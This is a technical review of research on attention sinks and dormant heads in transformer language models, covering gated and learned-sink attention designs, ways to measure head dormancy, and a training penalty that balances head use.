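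Depth is the most important factor in the over-mixing account and the hardest to isolate. Sun and colleagues came closest when they replaced every feed-forward block with another attention layer, which doubled the number of attention layers. The share of heads with a strong sink rose from 46.0% to 73.9%. If the new layers have as many heads as the old ones, the number of heads without a strong sink hardly changed, which would fit the idea that a model needs only a certain number of active heads.

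But the change also removed the feed-forward blocks, which affect sinks too. When Sun and colleagues replaced the usual feed-forward design with an older one called GeLU, the share rose to 69.3% at the same perplexity of 10.1. Most of the increase in the attention-only model might therefore be unrelated to depth. The GeLU result also makes comparisons between model families less reliable, since two 7B models that predict text equally well can differ by 23 percentage points in this share.

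Sinks keep growing as training continues, so the effect of size is hard to separate from the effect of training when larger models get more text. Fu and colleagues used 20 tokens per parameter, so they trained their 2B model on over three times as much text as their 0.6B model. Meta trained all three sizes of Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, so differences in the amount of data probably don't explain the growth across those models.

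The learning rate also affects how common sinks are. In Sun and colleagues' 7B model, raising it from 0.000075 to 0.0006 increased the share of heads with a strong sink from 18.6% to 51.5%. In Gu and colleagues' small model, the sink rate was 2.9% at a learning rate of 0.0001 and 32.2% at 0.0008. Training four times as long at the lower rate raised the sink rate to only 6.3%, although the model reached a lower loss than the one trained at the higher rate. Developers usually choose lower learning rates for larger models, which should counteract any growth in sinks with model size.

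Context length had a large effect in Barbero and colleagues' small models, where sinks developed faster at longer contexts until the effect levelled off.

In Sun and colleagues' 7B models, the maximum length hardly affected the sinks, but leaving short contexts out of the training loss removed most of them. The share was only 8.0% with the loss computed on positions 1,024 to 5,120, and 5.8% on positions 2,048 to 6,144. Both ranges contain about as many positions as the standard setup, so training on fewer positions per text doesn't explain the drop.

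Developers often use the same context length for every model size in a family, so context length is more of a problem when comparing models across families or generations.

### A comparison that would settle the question

Most of the work could use existing models. Llama 3.1 covers 8B to 405B, and Qwen2.5 covers 0.5B to 72B. For each model, a researcher would:

1. Run the same prose, code, maths and dialogue at two fixed lengths, with any BOS token used as in training.
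2. Find the model's sinks, then record each head's total attention to them and its output norm after the output matrix, as a fraction of the residual stream's norm. Report full distributions and numbers of heads as well as percentages.
3. Rank the heads by one score chosen in advance, using separate texts. Remove growing groups of heads until the average loss rises by a fixed amount, such as 0.02 nats per token. Do this with a fixed list and again with a new list for each input.
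4. Repeat the removals with random heads from the same layers, and test generated solutions as well as multiple-choice answers.
5. Measure what share of the removable heads is dormant, and compare it with the share of all heads that is dormant.

The comparison needs a manageable amount of computing because it requires no training. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter per token, so a million tokens take about $8\times10^{17}$ operations in the 405B model. That is 34 minutes on one GPU at 400 trillion operations per second, although the model needs several GPUs to fit in memory. A hundred removal tests of a million tokens each would take under 60 GPU-hours.

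The results would distinguish between these possibilities:

| Dormant share as size grows | Removable share as size grows | Likely explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rises | Rises, and most of the added share is dormant heads | Dormancy makes larger models easier to prune |
| Rises | Rises, but most of the added share is active heads | Duplication, compensation or a longer residual stream |
| Rises | Stays flat | Small outputs matter more in combination, or the heads are active on some of the test inputs |
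| Stays flat | Rises | Larger models have more spare heads for reasons other than dormancy |

Depth, width and head count grow together in existing models, so comparing those models can't show which one is responsible for differences in dormancy. Separating them requires training a set of smaller models, perhaps around a billion parameters, in which some vary in depth with the number of heads per layer fixed, and others vary in heads per layer with depth fixed. Head dimension, key and value sharing, context length and training data should be the same throughout, with the learning rate tuned separately for each model. A second set, with training data scaled in proportion to model size, would show how much of the usual trend comes from longer training.

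The most useful measurement would be a removal test on Llama 3.1 70B, with the same prompts, scores and margin that Sandoval-Segura and colleagues used for the 8B model. The sink rate rises most between these two sizes, so a link between dormancy and prunability should be easiest to see there.

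## Judging dormancy in models with a built-in way to attend to nothing

Some recent models have a modified attention layer that lets a head output almost nothing without attending to a sink token. The usual sink score fails on these models because a head can be dormant while giving the first token hardly any attention. These models also make it possible to test whether sinks cause dormancy. If they do, heads should be more active once the sinks are gone.

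### Designs that replace the sink token

The simplest change adds a constant to the softmax denominator. As *Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026) recounts, Miller proposed this in 2023 under the name "off-by-one" attention. If $z_j$ is the logit of token $j$, its weight becomes

$$\alpha_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{1+\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

The 1 added to the softmax denominator acts like an extra token with a logit of 0 and a value vector of zero, so the weights on the real tokens can add up to less than one. If 100 tokens each have a logit of −7.55, their weights add up to 0.05, and the head's output is a twentieth of what it would be with an ordinary softmax.

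GPT-OSS, a pair of models whose weights OpenAI published in August 2025, replaces the constant with a number $b$ that each head learns in training. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes it as a learned bias in the denominator, which lets a head ignore every token:

$$\alpha_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{e^{b}+\sum_k e^{z_k}}, \qquad \text{gate} = \sigma\Big(\log\sum_k e^{z_k} - b\Big)$$

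The gate has the same form as the implicit gate of an ordinary sink, except that the learned sink's logit $b$ is fixed after training, while an ordinary sink's logit depends on the current token's query. A head with a learned sink can therefore only close its gate by giving every real token a logit well below $b$.

Two other designs come from Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2023), in *Quantizable Transformers*. They wanted models that still work when an engineer stores their numbers in 8 bits to save memory, which extreme activations make difficult. In two late layers of BERT, over 97% of the extreme values were at delimiters, and the heads involved put most of their attention there and wrote almost nothing. Their clipped softmax stretches the weights slightly and cuts off whatever falls outside the range from 0 to 1:

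$$\alpha_j = \text{clip}\big((\zeta-\gamma)\,\text{softmax}(z)_j+\gamma,\;0,\;1\big), \qquad \zeta\ge 1,\ \gamma\le 0$$

With $\zeta=1$ and $\gamma=-0.03$, any weight below about 0.029 becomes exactly zero. A head that spreads its attention evenly over 128 tokens gives each a weight of about 0.008, so its output is zero.

Their other design multiplies the head's output by an explicit gate, which a small trained function $G$ computes from the current token's vector $x$:

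$$o = \sigma\big(G(x)\big)\sum_j \alpha_j v_j$$

Both designs worked well in BERT. Converting the ordinary model to 8 bits raised its perplexity from 4.49 to 1,294, while the clipped model went from 4.39 to 4.52 and the gated one from 4.45 to 4.65. In OPT-125M, a small left-to-right model, gating helped, but clipping raised perplexity from 15.84 to 16.29 even before the conversion. Bondarenko and colleagues have no explanation for this. Part of the reason may be that early tokens in a left-to-right model have few others to attend to. Attention spread evenly over ten tokens gives each one 0.1, which is well above the cut-off.

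In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared more than 30 gate variants and chose an explicit gate between the attention step and the output matrix. The gate can be a single number per head or a separate number for each dimension of the head's output. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next uses the second kind.

### What to measure instead of the sink score

Each design has its own quantity that shows how far a head is switched off:

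| Design | How open the head is |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary softmax | One minus the weight on sink tokens |
| Constant or learned sink in the denominator | Sum of the weights on real tokens |
| Clipped softmax | Sum of the weights after clipping |
| Explicit gate | The gate's value |

In GPT-OSS, a head with a gate value of 0.05 puts only 5% of its attention on real tokens. Its first-token score would therefore be close to zero, which in an ordinary model suggests an active head. Entropy can also mislead in a clipped model, where a head may switch off by spreading its attention as widely as possible.

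Fast attention code such as FlashAttention doesn't return the weights, but it does return the logarithm of the softmax denominator for each token. Fu and colleagues point out that this logarithm is enough to compute the gate. For a learned sink, one runs the standard code over the real tokens, subtracts $b$ from the logarithm and applies the sigmoid.

The first token can still act as a sink in models with a built-in way to attend to nothing. Fu and colleagues report that it can still receive substantial attention in DeepSeek-V4, a 2026 model with a learned sink. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports that in a 10-billion-parameter pilot model, a GPT-OSS-style learned sink absorbed a lot of attention in some heads, while the first token stayed dominant in others. The developers dropped the learned sink because it brought no clear gain. First-token sinks may persist because the first token's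 logit can vary with the query, while the learned sink's logit $b$ can't.

It is therefore safer to combine everything that can close a head. If $g$ is the explicit gate (1 if there is none) and $\mathcal{S}$ contains the learned sink and every sink token, then

$$\text{total gate} = g\,\Big(1-\sum_{s\in\mathcal{S}}\alpha_s\Big)$$

This formula still assumes that the sink tokens have short value vectors, which may not hold in DeepSeek-V4. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes attention layers that merge several neighbouring tokens into one entry, which serves as both key and value. A researcher can therefore measure attention only to the entry that contains the first token, not to that token alone. Because the key and the value are the same vector, the entry can't have a long key and a short value. It could still add very little if the output matrix maps its direction to almost nothing, but a researcher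 would have to measure the norm after that matrix to detect this.

Gate values are also hard to compare between heads. A head whose gate stays at 0.1 can write as much as one whose gate is fully open if its value vectors are ten times as long. If each dimension has its own gate, an average of 0.12 could mean that all the gates are nearly closed, or that 15 of 128 are fully open and the rest are shut.

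The output norm avoids most of these problems, which is another reason to prefer it as the default score. In a gated model, the code has to record the norm after the gate. Many analysis tools read the attention output before the gate, where a head whose gate is closed still looks fully active.

A head's gate also depends on how many tokens the head can attend to, which varies by layer type. In GPT-OSS, every other layer attends only to the last 128 tokens. Suppose a head has a $b$ of 7.8 and every token it can attend to has a logit of 0. Its gate would be 0.05 with 128 tokens and 0.98 with the 131,072 tokens that a full-attention layer can reach. Heads are therefore best compared with others in layers of the same type, on texts of the same length.

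Some layers in newer models have no softmax. In *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026) describe Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. In 69 of its 93 layers, a fixed-size memory replaces attention over individual tokens, and the other 24 use gated attention. Those 69 layers have no attention weights for computing a sink score, so only output norms and removal tests can identify quiet heads there. Rizwan and colleagues note that Kimi K3's technical report gives benchmark scores but no measurements of sinks.

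### Heads stay quiet when the sinks go

Qiu and colleagues trained models with 15 billion parameters that differed in their gates. The table gives the average gate value, the average share of attention on the first token, and the perplexity:

| Gate | Average value | First-token attention | Perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | | 46.7% | 6.026 |
| One per dimension | 0.116 | 4.8% | 5.761 |
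| One per head | 0.172 | 7.3% | 5.792 |
| One per dimension, shared by all heads | 0.271 | 30.1% | 5.801 |
| One per dimension, same for every input | 0.335 | 36.4% | 5.917 |
| One per dimension, never below 0.5 | 0.653 | 45.1% | 5.900 |

With a gate for each head or dimension, the sinks nearly disappear, but the gates are mostly closed, so the heads stay quiet through the gates instead. In the last row, where the gate can't go below 0.5, first-token attention returns almost to its original level, which suggests that sinks compensate when the gate can't close.

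These averages don't show exactly how much smaller or larger the heads' outputs became, because the value vectors may have grown to compensate for the low gates. Measuring output norms in the same models would settle this. But the results are very hard to reconcile with the idea that heads are idle merely because a sink token draws their attention away.

Sun and colleagues, whose per-head gate removed most of the sinks in their 7-billion-parameter models, also tried a separate gate for each dimension, which left only 4.5% of heads with a strong sink. They then varied what information a per-head gate could use:

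| What the gate depends on | Heads with a strong sink |
| --- | --- |
| No gate | 46.0% |
| Nothing (a fixed value for each head) | 41.3% |
| The token's vector at the current layer | 6.4% |

In two further variants, a gate based on the token's position left the share at 41.1%, and one based on the token's original embedding left it at 31.1%. So to replace the sink, a gate needs the vector that earlier layers have built up from the context, not just the token's identity. This is consistent with heads being dormant in some contexts and active in others, since a head that was always idle would need only a fixed gate.

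Rizwan and colleagues failed to reproduce the effect of gating, but their models had only about a million parameters. They acknowledge that a mechanism can work in large models without appearing in models as small as theirs. Because the experiments at 7 billion and 15 billion parameters agree, model size is a more likely explanation for their result than an error in the earlier work.

### Uneven head use under three kinds of attention

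In the broadest comparison, Fu and colleagues trained models with 0.6, 1 and 2 billion parameters from scratch, each with ordinary attention, a learned sink or an explicit gate. They measured how unevenly each layer $\ell$ used its heads by dividing the standard deviation of the heads' average gates by their mean. They then averaged this ratio, $\text{CV}_\ell$, over layers.

This imbalance rose and then levelled off in all nine combinations of size and attention type. Fu and colleagues call this head collapse, after a problem in mixture-of-experts models, where training can leave a model relying on a few experts and barely using the others. They saw the same imbalance in the released GPT-OSS and Qwen3-Next models.

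The measure doesn't reflect how open a layer's gates are overall, and its maximum depends on the number of heads. A layer of $H$ heads reaches the maximum, $\sqrt{H-1}$, when only one head is ever active. This is 3 for the smallest models, which have 10 heads per layer, and 3.9 for the largest, which have 16. The measure is therefore a poor way to compare models of different sizes, though it works for comparing attention types at the same size.

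The three types did differ in timing. With an explicit gate, the imbalance rose sharply early in training and then stayed level. With ordinary attention or a learned sink, it grew gradually, and the swings were larger with ordinary attention.

To explain this, Fu and colleagues propose that heads can only become unequal once they have a working gate. An ordinary model has to build one by shrinking the first token's value vector and moving attention to that token. A model with a learned sink can skip the shrinking because the sink has no value vector, and a model with an explicit gate has one from the start. The timing fits this hypothesis, but the designs also differ in other ways, such as how directly the gate responds to the current token.

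Together, the comparison and the low gates in Qiu and colleagues' models show fairly clearly that removing the sink token doesn't end dormancy. The sink is therefore better seen as the means by which an ordinary head becomes dormant. The cause must be either what training rewards or that some heads learn less than others early in training and never catch up.

### A penalty for uneven gates

If heads are idle because they fell behind, it should help to push the model to use them. Fu and colleagues added this term to the training loss:

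$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{balance}} = \lambda\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} H\,\text{CV}_\ell^2$$

They set $\lambda$ to 0.0001. In the 2-billion-parameter model, which has 32 layers of 16 heads, an imbalance of 1 in every layer would add about 0.05 to the loss.

The next table compares models trained with and without the penalty. Bits per byte measures how well a model predicts unseen text, and lower is better. The benchmark score is an average over ten tests.

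| Size | Attention | Bits per byte | Benchmark average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6B | Ordinary | 0.8152 → 0.8123 | 39.54 → 40.82 |
| 0.6B | Learned sink | 0.8123 → 0.8116 | 40.31 → 41.11 |
| 0.6B | Explicit gate | 0.8176 → 0.8121 | 40.43 → 41.35 |
| 1B | Ordinary | 0.7591 → 0.7562 | 42.59 → 43.35 |
| 1B | Learned sink | 0.7583 → 0.7567 | 43.27 → 43.75 |
| 1B | Explicit gate | 0.7572 → 0.7547 | 42.69 → 43.98 |
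| 2B | Ordinary | 0.7243 → 0.7198 | 45.46 → 46.83 |
| 2B | Learned sink | 0.7226 → 0.7202 | 46.35 → 46.50 |
| 2B | Explicit gate | 0.7232 → 0.7197 | 46.30 → 47.70 |

Both measures improved in all nine cases, which would be unlikely if the penalty had no effect. At every size, the ordinary model with the penalty also scored higher on the benchmarks than either alternative design without it. Spreading the work seems to have helped at least as much as removing the sink.

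The gains are small, though. For the 2-billion-parameter model with ordinary attention, the penalty lowered bits per byte by 0.0045. Going from 1 to 2 billion parameters, with twice the training text, lowered it by 0.0348, nearly eight times as much.

Individual benchmark gains are also uncertain. On HumanEval, one of the ten tests, the smallest ordinary model solved 10 of 164 programming problems without the penalty and 16 with it. Those six problems account for more than a quarter of its 1.28-point average gain. The table gives one result per setting and doesn't show how much the scores would vary if the same model were trained again, so the consistent direction of the gains is better evidence than the size of any one of them.

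When Fu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B with the penalty on every head, the dominant heads' gates stayed high and the other heads' gates rose to match, until nearly all were wide open. For fine-tuning, they therefore exempted the most active heads in each layer and balanced only the rest.

With this version, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 58.97 on six reasoning tests and 43.98 on six long-text tests, compared with 56.50 and 40.51 after ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. Half of the reasoning gain came from one test, ProcessBench, where the score was 31.14 instead of 23.63. The other five gained about 1.5 points on average. The long-text results ranged from a gain of 8.8 points to a loss of 4.5. As with Qwen3-8B, some of the benefit may come from limiting damage done by the fine-tuning.

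### Wasted capacity or useful restraint

These gains suggest that some idle heads were wasted capacity. On Barbero and colleagues' over-mixing account, however, quiet heads keep the tokens' representations from blurring together, so forcing them open should do harm, especially in deep models. The penalty did no harm, but it doesn't force a layer to write more in total. Suppose one of 16 heads has an average gate of 0.85 and the others are at 0.05. The gates add up to 1.6 and the imbalance is about 1.9. Setting all 16 to 0.1 brings the imbalance to zero without changing the total. The results therefore count against the idea that particular heads have to stay quiet, but they are compatible with a limit on how much a whole layer can usefully mix. Comparing the average gate in each layer with and without the penalty would show whether total activity rose.

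Depth is another reason for caution. The largest model that Fu and colleagues trained from scratch has 32 layers, while Llama 3.1 405B has 126. If over-mixing compounds with depth, a penalty that helps the 32-layer model could hurt the deeper one.

Qiu and colleagues' experiments contain some evidence that giving heads a gate that can close helps a model more than adding heads. Raising the number of query heads per layer from 32 to 48 added 201 million parameters and lowered perplexity from 6.026 to 5.953. Giving each of the original 32 heads a gate added only 1.6 million parameters and lowered perplexity to 5.792.

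A gate can close, but it also puts a non-linear step between the value vectors and the output matrix, which otherwise amount to a single linear map. To isolate the effect of that step, Qiu and colleagues tried normalising each head's output instead, which gives it roughly the same length on every input. This lowered perplexity to 5.847, most of the way to the gated result, even though it stops a head from going quiet by shrinking its output. If small outputs were essential, that change should have hurt performance. However, a head could still have almost no effect when idle if the output matrix learned to map the direction it writes then to almost nothing.

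The published results suggest that both readings are partly right. Some heads in ordinary models could do more than they do, and it is still useful for a head to be able to write little on a given input. How much each reading applies to a large model is uncertain, and a removal test would be more informative than another benchmark average. Fu and colleagues' models come in pairs that differ only in the penalty. If the penalty makes idle heads do useful work, zeroing the least active 10% of heads should reduce performance more in the model trained with it than in the one trained without it. If performance drops equally in both, the gain must have come from something other than the newly active heads.
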